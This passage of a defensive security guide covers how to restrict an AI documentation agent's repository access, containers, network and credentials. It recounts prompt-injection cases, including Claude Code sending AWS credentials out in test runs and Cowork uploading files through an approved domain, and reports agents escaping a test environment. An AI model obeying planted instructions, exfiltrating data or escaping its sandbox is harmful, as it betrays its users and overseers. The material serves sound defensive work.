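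Companies that run GitLab on their own servers have a much better option, even in the free tier. GitLab's *Git server hooks* describes scripts that run on the server before it accepts a push and can reject the whole push. GitLab gives the script the name of the account that pushed, so a few lines can require that every file changed by the documentation agent's account is in `docs/`, without restricting other accounts. This is a true path allowlist for one account, and neither the agent nor its code can remove it. The script can also return a message explaining the refusal. Customers of GitLab.com, the hosted service, cannot install such hooks and depend on the pipeline check or on approvals.

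### Approval by a file's owners

Required approvals are the last barrier before the main branch. They do not stop the agent from pushing a branch, starting a pipeline or publishing text, but they can still block a merge when every earlier limit has failed. How well they work depends on how carefully the approver reviews the change.

On both services, a `CODEOWNERS` file assigns people or teams to paths, and a setting on the protected branch makes their approval compulsory. For each changed file, the last matching line counts. GitHub does not allow exceptions marked with `!` in this file, so the company assigns everything to one team first and then reassigns the manual:

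```
*       @company/maintainers
/docs/  @company/writers
```

A merge request that touches `src/` now needs a maintainer's approval, while one that touches only the manual needs a writer's. Both services use the version of `CODEOWNERS` on the target branch, so the agent can't waive approval for a merge request by editing the file in that request. If someone merges the edit, though, it applies to later merge requests, which is why GitHub advises giving the file itself an owner.

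The line that starts with `*` matters especially on GitLab, because a file that matches no line there needs no owner's approval. This includes new files and files moved or renamed on the target branch while the merge request was open. GitLab also lets a company divide the list into named sections. According to GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*, a default owner outside any section must always approve, even if a documentation section also matches the file. A company that wants writers' approval to be enough for manual pages should therefore put the default line and the documentation line in the same part of the file, as above.

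GitHub has a newer alternative that doesn't use the file. An administrator can require approval from particular teams for particular paths, and the rule is stored in the repository's settings, where no merge request can change it. The patterns now accept exceptions, according to GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026). The pattern `*` followed by `!docs/**` requires a maintainer's approval for everything outside the manual. GitHub applies the patterns in order, so adding `docs/conf.py` as a third line brings that file back under the rule. The rule must require at least one approval, because a team with zero required approvals is only notified.

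GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) presents the rule as an addition to `CODEOWNERS`, which remains the way to name individual people and request optional reviews. Reviews can be delayed because GitHub Agentic Workflows opens merge requests as drafts by default, and GitHub does not automatically ask code owners for a review until someone marks the draft as ready.

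### Why documentation is not harmless

Even a patch that changes nothing but Markdown pages can do damage, because people and programs act on what a manual tells them.

**Other agents take documentation as instructions.** Anthropic warns that unusual instructions in a repository's README can influence what Claude Code does. Some documentation folders also contain files written for agents. GitLab's *AI agent instruction files for documentation* describes an `AGENTS.md` in the documentation folder of GitLab's own code, which automatically applies to all documentation work there, and a `CLAUDE.md` that imports it. Agents load these files at the start of a conversation, and every unattended run starts a new conversation, so a bad sentence merged into these files can affect the next run.

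The limits on the documentation agent do not apply to other agents that read its pages. A developer's own agent may be able to edit the program, run commands and use the developer's credentials. An outsider who plants a sentence in the manual through the restricted agent could therefore influence a less restricted one.

GitHub's protected list covers some of this risk, but the files on it depend partly on which agent the workflow runs. GitHub adds `AGENTS.md` for Copilot and Codex, and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude. A company whose developers use several agents should therefore test whether the check refuses both a new `docs/CLAUDE.md` and a new `docs/AGENTS.md`. A list of file names doesn't help if the instruction is in an ordinary page.

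Many readers paste commands from installation guides without studying them. If the agent gets a package name slightly wrong, they may install a stranger's package, and an attacker can register a likely misspelling in advance. A page can also do harm without malicious code, for example by advising readers to turn off a security check to get rid of an error message.

**Links can lead to harmful sites.** A link's visible text need not match its address, so a page can offer "the official download" and send readers to another site. An address that is harmless during review may also change hands later. If a page loads an image from an outside server, the server's owner may learn the IP address of everyone who opens the page.

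A path allowlist cannot detect any of this, because the changes are in files the agent is supposed to edit. A program can, however, list every new web address and changed command at the top of the merge request, so that the reviewer does not have to find them among the rewritten paragraphs.

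## What should the agent's account be allowed to do in the repository?

The permission an agent needs to open a merge request usually lets it do much more. The agent first has to push its changes to a branch, and on most hosting services an account that can push to one branch can push to every unprotected branch and change any file there. GitHub calls this permission "contents: write". It also covers deleting branches and merging, which have no separate permission on GitHub. GitLab groups its permissions into roles, and Developer, the lowest role that can push, can also start pipelines.

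GitHub doesn't protect any branch until an administrator adds a rule, so in a new repository an agent with the "contents: write" permission can push straight to the main branch. GitLab protects the main branch by default and lets only Maintainers, the role above Developer, push to it or merge into it. On both services, colleagues' unfinished branches are usually unprotected, so an agent could overwrite or delete them by mistake.

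According to the newsletter Main Branch, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could dismiss a review that blocked a merge, until GitHub let administrators limit this to named people, teams and apps. A company should set that limit before it gives an agent write access, or the agent could dismiss a review blocking its own change.

### Permissions to grant and refuse

In *Sandboxing coding agents*, the security engineer Micah Lee writes that the only GitHub permissions he has needed to give any agent are read and write access to a repository's contents, issues and merge requests, and read access to its pipeline runs, commit statuses and metadata. The documentation agent needs less because it doesn't work on issues, and less still if another job pushes its branch.

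| GitHub permission | What write access allows | Agent pushes its own branch | Another job pushes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | pushing to any unprotected branch, merging | read and write | read |
| Pull requests | opening and editing merge requests | read and write | read |
| Issues | opening and editing issues | none | none |
| Workflows | editing pipeline files | none | none |
| Administration | changing settings, deleting or transferring the repository | none | none |
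| Repository creation | creating new repositories | none | none |
| Installation repositories | giving installed apps access to the repository | none | none |

The last two permissions are new, and the documentation agent should have neither, given how the screenshot leak happened. Before October 2026, a program that created repositories needed the administration permission, which also let it delete them. GitHub (2026) then added a narrower permission for creating repositories. The "installation repositories" permission is easy to overlook, but an agent that held it could give the company's code to an app that had no access before.

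An administrator can allow particular accounts to bypass a branch's rules, and this right doesn't appear in the list of permissions. The interface that GitHub (2026) now recommends for programs that merge can use such a bypass, so the agent's account should not be on any bypass list.

The agent's access should also cover only one repository, since GitLost depended on wider access. Lee restricts his agents by choosing "Only select repositories" when he creates an access token. A company can do the same with a GitHub App, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. The app's access tokens expire after one hour (GitHub, 2026).

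### An agent with its own write permission

Lee's set-up is a simple version of the first design. Each sandbox gets a short-lived access token for one repository, with the permissions listed above. The sandbox software also accepts a single GitHub credential for all sandboxes, and its documentation tells users to set it up that way. Lee advises against this because every agent could then reach his whole account. In his test, he asked Claude to add something clever to the README and propose the change. The agent opened the merge request in 30 seconds without asking for permission.

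GitHub Agentic Workflows would have blocked that patch by default because `README.md` is on its list of protected files. An access token has no such check, so Lee's agent can change any file his permissions cover on any unprotected branch of that repository.

The access token also belongs to Lee's own account. The commits carry the name "Micah Lee (agent)", but GitHub treats the push as his, so a rule that names accounts applies equally to him and his agent. That matters little for one developer working on his own projects, but a company should give the agent its own identity.

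Copilot cloud agent has a much narrower write permission. It can push to only one branch, normally a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`. GitHub performs simple pushes for the agent, which can't run `git push` or other git commands directly. The agent also can't approve or merge a merge request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. But if someone mentions it on an existing merge request, it can write to that request's branch, which may hold a colleague's work. The permission also doesn't restrict which files the agent changes, so it can still edit `src/` on its own branch unless one of the path checks stops it.

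This design lets an agent push, read the check results, correct its mistake and push again within one run. It also works with almost any agent and hosting service. But each push, including any password the agent has put in a page, reaches the server before a scanner or reviewer can inspect it.

### An agent that can only request writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses staged writes instead, in these steps:

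1. GitHub starts the agent in a job whose access token can only read. The agent edits files and commits them inside its container.
2. To ask for a merge request, the agent calls a tool that checks the format of the request and records it in a file. The program behind this tool has no access to GitHub's interface for making changes.
3. When the agent finishes, GitHub Actions stores the request together with a patch containing every commit since the agent's starting point.
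4. A second job, which has write permission, reads both. It rejects kinds of request that the operator hasn't allowed, enforces limits on their number, removes secrets and unwanted links from the text, and applies the path allowlist.
5. The same job applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the merge request.

If the main branch has changed in the meantime, the second job tries to apply the patch to the latest version. If they conflict, GitHub starts the new branch from the older commit and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.

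GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that the agent's job have no write permission and that only a second job hold write credentials. An attacker who takes over the agent gains only read access and needs another way into the second job to write anything. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, and would misuse the channels it was given.

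The specification also argues against the alternatives, on the grounds that a complete ban on writing reduces the agent to an adviser, a person who must approve every action becomes a bottleneck, and broad permissions are too dangerous. This is a good argument against giving an agent a developer's full access, but it is less persuasive against a permission as narrow as Copilot's.

Staging has drawbacks. The writes happen after the agent has stopped, so an agent whose patch fails a check can't correct it in the same run. The operator must also foresee every kind of write the task requires. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still produce plausible but inappropriate content within the limits set for it, as happened with the comment in GitLost. The specification describes the cleaning step for titles, descriptions and comments but not for the files in a patch, so a password in a manual page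 could still get through.

Someone can also undo the separation by accident. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover write permissions granted directly or jobs that users add themselves. If a developer adds a job that pushes generated pages with its own credential, those pages skip the checks. GitHub also uses a single organisation-wide setting to let pipelines create and approve merge requests, so a company that turns it on to let pipelines create them also lets pipelines approve them.

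Staged writes are the better choice for the documentation agent because the agent makes one small patch per run and rarely needs to see a test result before it finishes. GitHub released its version on 28 October for its Free, Team and Enterprise plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Copilot's single branch suits an agent that must work through several rounds of test failures. On GitLab, a company can build a similar separation by running the agent in one job with read access and checking the paths in a second job that pushes the changes.

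### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab's own agents have write access, but GitLab limits that access based on who started the run, as its *Composite identity* explains. When someone turns on a flow for a project, GitLab creates a service account for the flow and adds it to the project with the Developer role. When a user starts the flow, GitLab creates a one-time identity for that run, with an access token that belongs to the service account but also carries the user's ID. GitLab allows each request only if both the service account and the user have access.

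Suppose a Maintainer starts the documentation agent, whose service account has the Developer role. The more restrictive role applies, so the run has a Developer's permissions. Under GitLab's defaults, it can't merge into the main branch or change project settings, even though the Maintainer can. If the person who starts the run has a lower role than Developer, that lower role applies, so nobody can use the agent to do something their own account couldn't do.

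Even with this rule, a Developer can change any file on any unprotected branch, so the documentation agent on GitLab still needs a path check.

The rule also fails to confine a run to one project. A run can reach every project that both the user and the service account can reach, even if the user has never used the flow there. If the company also adds the documentation agent's account to its billing project, a developer on both projects could start a run for the manual that can also read the billing code. Some users, such as the owners of the top-level group, can reach every project in it, so only the service account's memberships limit their runs. GitLab's ready-made flows are the most exposed, because GitLab adds their service account to every project that has such flows switched on. To prevent this, a company can create a custom flow with its own service account and add that account to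 only one project.

No user triggers a scheduled run, so the service account's role is the only limit on what the flow can do. A company that schedules the agent nightly should therefore check that account's role and project memberships especially carefully. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for the company's own developers, explains that GitLab normally names the person who asked the agent for a change as the merge request's author, so that they can't also approve it. When no person started the run, the service account is the author, so this safeguard doesn't prevent any person from approving the change.

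A GitLab run also uses two access tokens with different permissions. One authenticates the flow, and the other belongs to the pipeline job in which the flow runs. Restricting one does not necessarily restrict the other.

### Who can start a run, and whose text it reads

A stranger can influence an agent by starting it or by writing something that it reads. GitHub lets only people with write access to the repository start Copilot cloud agent, and comments from anyone else never reach it. GitHub also removes text that is hidden on the page, such as HTML comments. But if a developer assigns a stranger's issue to Copilot, the agent still has to read the visible description to do the work.

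GitHub Agentic Workflows has a more adjustable control called integrity filtering, which removes content from the agent's view according to who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* lists five levels:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| `merged` | merged merge requests and commits on the main branch |
| `approved` | content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
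| `unapproved` | content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| `none` | content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| `blocked` | content from users whom the operator has blocked |

The operator sets a minimum level and can also restrict the agent to one repository:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    repos: "example-co/app"
    min-integrity: approved
```

GitHub Next recommends `approved` for documentation agents. In a public repository, this should hide an outsider's issue like the one in GitLost, but in a private one it hides almost nothing because everything there already counts as approved. The documentation agent could use the stricter `merged`, since it starts after a code change is merged. It wouldn't see open discussions that might explain the change, but the code is usually enough to correct a manual.

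Maintainers can make an exception for one issue by adding a label that raises it to `approved`, which is useful when an outsider reports a confusing page and a writer wants the agent to fix it. The operator can also enable emoji reactions, so that a maintainer's thumbs-up shows a comment to the agent and a thumbs-down hides it. A thumbs-down overrides a thumbs-up, and nothing can readmit a blocked user. Labels seem safer than reactions, because people often give a thumbs-up out of politeness and may forget that it also exposes the agent to the comment. Authors can usually edit an issue after someone has endorsed it, so a company should test whether an edited issue keeps its endorsement.

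Integrity filtering is based on an established security model that tags each piece of data by how far to trust it and how secret it is. The agent may read only data that has at least the trust tags it requires. It may write secret data only to places with the same secrecy tags, which would stop text from a private repository from appearing in a public issue. GitHub Next says the software records the secrecy tags but does not yet enforce the rule on writing, so the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. The filter also doesn't help if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, or if a maintainer merges a stranger's code with a malicious instruction in a comment, because it would give that comment its highest level of trust.

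### Limits on the number and state of merge requests

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but not how often. An agent that may open one merge request could open a hundred and bury the reviewers. With staged writes, the second job can enforce a limit, and GitHub's default is one merge request per run. A suitable configuration for the documentation agent is:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
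    max: 1
    draft: true
    expires: 14
```

The `draft` setting forces every merge request to start as a draft, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready. The agent can't override this setting during a run. The `expires` setting closes the merge request after 14 days, but works only when the request is in the same repository as the workflow.

These limits apply to each run, so the company also has to limit the number of runs. At 50 runs a day, the agent could open 50 merge requests a day, and up to 700 could be open at once before the oldest expired. Automatic closing stops the backlog from growing forever, but it also discards good corrections that nobody had time to read.

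Other settings can give the agent more access. `recreate-ref` lets the second job delete and replace an existing branch, which the documentation agent doesn't need to do. `push-to-pull-request-branch` lets the agent add commits to an existing merge request to respond to reviewers. If the target is set to `"*"` and no label or title prefix is required, the agent can add commits to anybody's merge request. GitHub warns about that combination when the user compiles the workflow, but doesn't forbid it.

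### Starting a pipeline is a permission too

A pipeline job runs code from the patch, so an agent that can start the job can use the job's credentials indirectly, however few permissions its own account has. For example, code in the patch could read the key for publishing the website and send it elsewhere.

On GitHub, the risk depends partly on where the branch is. GitHub normally withholds secrets from pipelines that start from a fork, but a branch in the company's own repository can receive them, and most agents put their branches there. The `pull_request_target` trigger gives the job access to the main repository's secrets even when the merge request comes from a fork. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that GitHub would block this trigger by default in public repositories from December 2. The default block does not apply to private repositories,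 where most companies keep their code.

With Copilot cloud agent, the pipeline waits until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows". That person should read the patch first, especially any changes to tests, build scripts and settings files. An administrator can let the pipeline start without approval.

Merge requests from GitHub Agentic Workflows don't start any checks by default. A company that wants checks can supply an extra access token, which the second job uses to push an empty commit that starts the pipeline. Without checks, nobody finds out whether the manual still builds until later in the review. If the main branch requires a check to pass before a merge, a check that never starts can also block the merge request indefinitely.

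Anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could traditionally start its pipelines. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, reports that since 17 September 2026 administrators have been able to specify which people, roles and apps may do so. The rules can apply to a single pipeline file, so the company could let the agent start a job that builds the manual and checks its links, but let only named people start the job that publishes the website. The build job should have read-only access and no secrets. GitHub Agentic Workflows produces ordinary pipeline files, so the same rules can also limit who starts the agent.

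GitLab has no separate permission for editing pipeline files. An agent with the Developer role can edit `.gitlab-ci.yml` on its own branch, and the pipeline for that branch will use the edited version. If an administrator marks a credential as "protected", GitLab withholds it from pipelines on unprotected branches. The company should mark the website's publishing key this way before the agent's first run.

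## What does running the agent in a container protect?

Path checks and account permissions protect the repository, but the agent also runs commands on a machine that may store other projects' files and the pipeline's credentials and have access to the company's internal network. A container keeps the agent from reaching these as long as nobody configures it to allow access.

### How a container works

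The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages memory, files, processes and network connections, and programs ask it for these through system calls. A container is a group of ordinary processes whose view of the machine the kernel restricts. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, describe the Linux features that container software combines:

- **Namespaces** give the container its own lists of processes, users and network interfaces. The agent can't stop a process outside the container because that process isn't on its list.
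- **A separate root folder** gives the container its own file system. It contains only the files that somebody put into the container or connected to it.
- **Control groups** cap the container's memory and processor time.
- **A system-call filter**, called seccomp, refuses requests that the container shouldn't need.

The kernel enforces all four restrictions, but programs in the container still call it directly, and every other container on the machine shares it. A kernel bug that the agent's code can reach may let the code bypass all four at once. A stricter filter leaves fewer bugs within reach, but it also breaks software. Agache and colleagues note that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

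A kernel flaw called Copy Fail, which researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026, had this effect. According to Docker (2026), code in a container with default settings could change what the host and other containers read from shared files. The flaw affected kernels going back to about 2017, and attackers had a working exploit before many Linux distributions had a patch. UCLA's security notice *linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026) warned that a malicious pipeline job could take over its runner.

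Ordinary hardening didn't help much. Schneier's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* points out that the flaw got past even the "Restricted" security standard of Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Docker's first emergency filter cut off the network for many 32-bit programs, so the company had to replace it. Docker calls a kernel update the real fix. A company that operates its own runners therefore has to patch them quickly, however carefully it has configured the containers.

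### What an attacker would have to break

A company can choose a lighter form of isolation than a container, or a stronger one.

A process sandbox restricts a program directly on the machine, without a container image. Like a container, it shares the host's kernel. Claude Code's sandbox and the one around GitLab's flows both work this way.

gVisor puts a second kernel, written from scratch, between the container and the host. It answers the container's system calls itself and makes only a small set of calls to the host's kernel. gVisor's developers say an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code.

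A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. Firecracker, which AWS built for its cloud services, creates small VMs that omit most of an ordinary computer's hardware. Code that takes over the VM's kernel still has to escape the VM monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. Firecracker's monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose alternative. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, calls containers weaker than small VMs. It leaves open whether macOS's built-in process sandbox is also weaker, because that depends on the attack.

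Two papers compare start-up times. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents its own process sandbox, and *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) presents a system that competes with Firecracker.

| Isolation | An attacker has to break | Start-up in *Sandlock* | Start-up in *Goldilocks Isolation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | the host's kernel, or a gap in the sandbox's rules | 6–30 ms | not measured |
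| Plain container (Docker) | the host's kernel | 300 ms | 570 ms |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | 200 ms | 680 ms |
| Firecracker | the VM's kernel, then the VM monitor | 100 ms | 2,400 ms |

The two Firecracker figures differ by a factor of 24, probably because each team set it up differently. Agache and colleagues, who built Firecracker, report less than 125 ms with a stripped-down kernel, and found that the standard Ubuntu kernel alone added 900 ms. The difference hardly matters for an agent that works for several minutes in one VM, but it would if every command got its own sandbox, which is the case Wang and Zheng designed their sandbox for.

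The other drawbacks are also small for a documentation agent. Firecracker's monitor adds about 3 MB of memory per VM, but Firecracker needs a processor that supports virtualisation and a host that exposes this support. In the 2020 tests, Firecracker completed about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, which could slow a large build but not the editing of a manual. gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, and programs can't use kernel features that gVisor hasn't reimplemented.

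A VM's security depends on its monitor and the code that simulates devices, so gVisor's *Security Model* and Anthropic both say that a VM isn't automatically safer than gVisor. Among companies that run strangers' code, Anthropic uses gVisor to run the code its chatbot writes, while the hosting services E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker VMs. I think the choice between gVisor and a VM matters less than whether a plain container shares its machine with anything valuable.

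GitHub Agentic Workflows, for example, runs the agent in a container inside the runner's VM. An attacker who escaped the container would be inside that VM, where other containers hold the run's credentials. They would still have to break out of the VM to reach anyone else's work. A company whose own runner handles several projects on one machine should use gVisor or a separate VM for each run, because the same escape could expose all the projects.

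Even stronger isolation can fail. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environment and hacked outside firms. Keys that can release software or access customer data should therefore be kept off the agent's machine entirely, not just out of its container.

### A container for the documentation agent

*Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper on overseeing coding agents, gives the settings of a hardened container that its authors built. The command below adapts them to the documentation agent. The memory and processor limits are my guesses, to be adjusted after a few runs.

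```
docker run --rm --name docs-run \
  --user 1001:1001 \
  --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=256m -e HOME=/tmp \
  --pids-limit=200 --memory=4g --cpus=2 \
  --network=none \
  -v "$PWD":/work:ro \
  -v "$PWD/docs":/work/docs \
  -v /run/agent-proxy.sock:/run/agent-proxy.sock \
  docs-agent
```

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| `--user 1001:1001` | The agent doesn't run as root, the account with full control of a Linux system, so it can't change files that belong to root. |
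| `--cap-drop=ALL` | The agent's programs can't use any of root's separate powers, such as reconfiguring the network. |
| `--security-opt=no-new-privileges` | A program can't gain extra rights by starting another one, such as `sudo`. |
| `--read-only` | The agent can't replace the tools installed in the container. |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | Temporary files stay in memory and disappear when the container stops. |
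| `--pids-limit`, `--memory`, `--cpus` | A runaway script can't exhaust the machine and stall other jobs. |
| `--network=none` | Programs can't connect to any other machine directly. |
| `--rm` | Files left in the container don't survive into the next run. |

The first `-v` line mounts the project in the container as read-only, and the second makes only `docs/` writable, so `.git` stays read-only. The third mounts a socket, a special file through which the agent can talk to a proxy outside the container. The proxy forwards approved network requests.

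The agent must not have access to Docker's socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`. Pipelines often give a job this socket so that it can build container images, but any program with access to it can start another container with the host's whole disk attached, which makes every other setting in the table pointless. Anthropic says that access to the socket effectively means access to the host. GitHub Agentic Workflows gives the socket to a separate trusted container, which needs it to start the agent's tools, and keeps it out of the agent's container.

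The command sets no time limit, so the pipeline job needs one. Thirty minutes would be more than enough time to correct a page, and that limit would have cut short Mythos 5's 34-hour attempt on a stranger's repository. Stopping the `docker` command doesn't always stop the container, so the job's last step should be `docker rm --force docs-run`, which must run even if an earlier step failed.

An agent can still leak secrets from a read-only folder, such as the testing passwords that developers often keep in a project's `.env` file. A fresh copy from the hosting service is safer because it holds only committed files, although some of those may contain passwords too. This was harder for GitHub because coding agents need the compilers and other tools already installed on the runner. GitHub makes the runner's whole file system visible as read-only, then hides selected folders by covering them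 with empty ones that exist only in memory.

### Choosing which hosts the agent can reach

Limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other. An agent with open network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere may be able to change the settings that restrict its network.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the network limit can't be left to the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. The prompt included a step to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to refuse. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would have prevented this.

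With `--network=none`, the agent still needs to reach its model. The agent program sends its requests to a port inside the container, and a small relay passes them through the socket to a proxy on the other side. The proxy forwards requests to hosts on a network allowlist and refuses the rest. Software that ignores the proxy settings can't bypass the proxy, because the container has no other connection.

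This check has two weaknesses. First, most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy sees only the host name that the program gives it, and a program can sometimes disguise a forbidden destination as a permitted one. The company can use a proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic, but the container must then trust the proxy's certificate. Second, even a genuinely permitted host may offer functions that the company never meant to allow.

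#### Files that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran code in a VM with a network allowlist. The list included `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's model. An outside researcher reported an attack that used this address to steal files.

The attack began with a malicious file in the user's working folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them through a file-storage function at the same address. The proxy allowed the upload because that address was approved, so the files reached the attacker's account even though the VM worked as designed.

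Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a safe destination, because the agent can use every function reachable at that domain, including ones the operator has never heard of. Anthropic fixed this case with a proxy that accepts requests to its service only if they carry the access token issued to that VM.

Anthropic also counts this as evidence that home-made components fail more often than established ones, since gVisor and its VM software held up while its own proxy did not. I find the first lesson more convincing. The proxy followed its list correctly, and a well-tested commercial proxy with the same list would also have passed the files on.

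The documentation agent is exposed in the same way because it also has to contact a model provider. Its proxy should accept only the company's own credential and only the URL path that returns the model's answers, not the one for storing files. The proxy can check both without decrypting anything if the agent program sends it unencrypted requests over the socket and the proxy encrypts them before forwarding them.

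The agent may not need to reach the repository's host, because the pipeline can copy the repository before the container starts and, with staged writes, another job pushes the result. Leaving `github.com` off the list closes a large opening, because anyone can create a repository or post text there, as the screenshot leak showed. If the agent has to build the manual to check it, the company can install the documentation builder in the container image instead of letting the agent download packages during the run.

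### Defaults on GitLab and GitHub

GitLab's default list of allowed network destinations is much shorter than Copilot cloud agent's. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* says that flows can reach only the GitLab instance by default. *Remote execution environment sandbox* gives the exact list, which also includes the service that runs the flows and two names, `localhost` and `host.docker.internal`, that can lead to other programs on the runner. Nobody can remove these entries, so a company should check what else is listening on that machine.

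Copilot's firewall is also on by default, but it permits more. It allows the GitHub hosts that the agent needs, plus GitHub's recommended list of package registries, container registries, certificate authorities and download sites for web browsers.

| | GitLab flows | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Package registries | blocked until someone allows them | allowed until someone blocks them |
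| Who can add hosts | the project, unless an administrator forbids it | the repository's administrators, unless the organisation forbids it |
| What the limit doesn't cover | the project's set-up script | set-up steps, and servers that provide extra tools |

Copilot's wider list suits an agent that writes code, because testing a project often starts with installing its packages. The documentation agent doesn't need to install packages, and an administrator can switch off the recommended list. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub reports the address and the command that made the request on the merge request, so the company can soon see whether the agent needed that access.

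GitLab also has an optional list of more than a hundred domains, including `github.com` and the general addresses of Amazon's and Google's storage services, where anyone with an account can keep files. By Anthropic's reasoning, turning the list on gives the agent many places to send the company's data. GitLab warns that these domains could be used this way.

GitLab doesn't enforce its short list if the sandbox software is missing from a custom container image or the runner doesn't let it start. The flow still runs, with a warning in the job's log but no network limits, so the agent can contact any address that the runner can reach. An administrator can make such jobs fail instead by selecting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". But this setting only checks for a program with the right name, and a project that supplies its own image or set-up script controls what that program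 does. A firewall on the runner's machine would still limit the agent's network access, because it doesn't depend on anything inside the job.

Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, and GitHub says sophisticated attacks may get around it. Copilot's set-up steps run outside the firewall. GitLab's set-up script also runs without such protection and can access the run's credentials. On both services, changes to the set-up deserve as much care as changes to the pipeline.

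The GitLab sandbox doesn't limit the agent to editing documentation either. It blocks the folder where SSH keys are usually stored, but lets the agent write anywhere in the project folder.

### Damage that isolation doesn't prevent

A container can't limit what a valid credential permits, and gVisor's developers say more generally that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". If the documentation agent can reach the hosting service and has an access token that can delete branches, the service will delete a branch for it just as it would for a developer. In GitLost, the agent never left its environment and did only what its permissions allowed.

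Running the agent in a container doesn't affect the content of its merge request. The patch has to leave the container, because producing it is the purpose of the run, and any wrong command, harmful link or copied password in the patch leaves too. The patch may also contain code that a pipeline later executes outside the container.

Strong isolation also makes the agent harder to watch, because security software on the host often can't see inside a VM.

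## How should the agent get and use credentials?

A container doesn't limit what somebody can do with a valid credential, so the best protection is to keep credentials out of the container. The documentation agent can do its whole job without holding one.

### The credentials one run needs

A run uses up to four credentials:

| Credential | What the run uses it for | How to keep it out of the agent's container |
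|---|---|---|
| Repository, read | copying the project | the pipeline copies the project before the container starts |
| Repository, write | pushing the branch and opening the merge request | a separate job does this after the agent has stopped |
| Model provider | every request to the model | a proxy outside the container adds the key |
| Package registry | downloading the company's private packages | the container image already includes them |

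The model provider's key is the hardest credential to keep away from the agent, because the agent program contacts the provider throughout the run. Public packages can be installed without a credential, and a manual rarely depends on private packages.

The quick set-up for Claude Code on GitLab is less strict. Anthropic tells users to store the model key as a pipeline variable, so the agent's job receives both that key and the access token that GitLab gives every job. If the access token lacks the permissions it needs, the guide suggests a project access token with the `api` scope, which allows much more than opening a merge request. Every program the agent starts in that job may be able to read both credentials.

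### Five ways to supply a credential

The table ranks the methods from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Who can read the credential | How long a stolen copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the code | everyone who can read the repository or its history | until someone cancels it |
| Stored as a pipeline variable | every program in a job that receives it | until someone cancels it |
| Read from a secrets manager when the job starts | programs in the jobs that the manager accepts | until someone cancels or replaces it |
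| Issued for a few minutes | programs in the jobs that the issuer accepts | minutes |
| Held by a credential proxy | the proxy | the agent has no copy to lose |

**In the code.** Putting credentials in code is a common mistake. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that sells software for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. Private repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret, probably because people are less careful when they don't expect strangers to look.

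People now also make this mistake in the configuration files that many agents use to connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These files often contain keys. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. It partly blames popular set-up guides that tell readers to paste the key into the file.

The credential can be stored in a **pipeline variable**. An administrator enters the value once in the project's settings, and the hosting service passes it to jobs. GitLab can "mask" a variable, which hides its value in the job's log but doesn't stop a program from reading it.

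A **secrets manager** stores credentials and releases them to callers who prove their identity. The company can replace a credential in one place and see which jobs requested it. However, the credential may still be valid for years.

The agent's credentials should expire within minutes, because people often fail to cancel leaked ones. GitGuardian retested the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. A credential that expires after ten minutes stops working even if nobody cancels it.

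A company that uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud can avoid storing a model key. The pipeline job instead proves its identity to the cloud provider and receives temporary credentials. Anthropic recommends this over long-lived keys where the provider supports it.

The best set-up combines several of these methods. For example, a credential proxy can get a short-lived credential from a secrets manager, which is better than keeping a permanent one in the proxy's configuration file.

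### A secrets-manager exchange, step by step

A secrets manager adds little security if the job needs a stored password to access it. GitLab avoids this by giving the job a signed token that identifies the project and branch it is running for. The job presents this token to the secrets manager, which uses it to determine which credentials to release.

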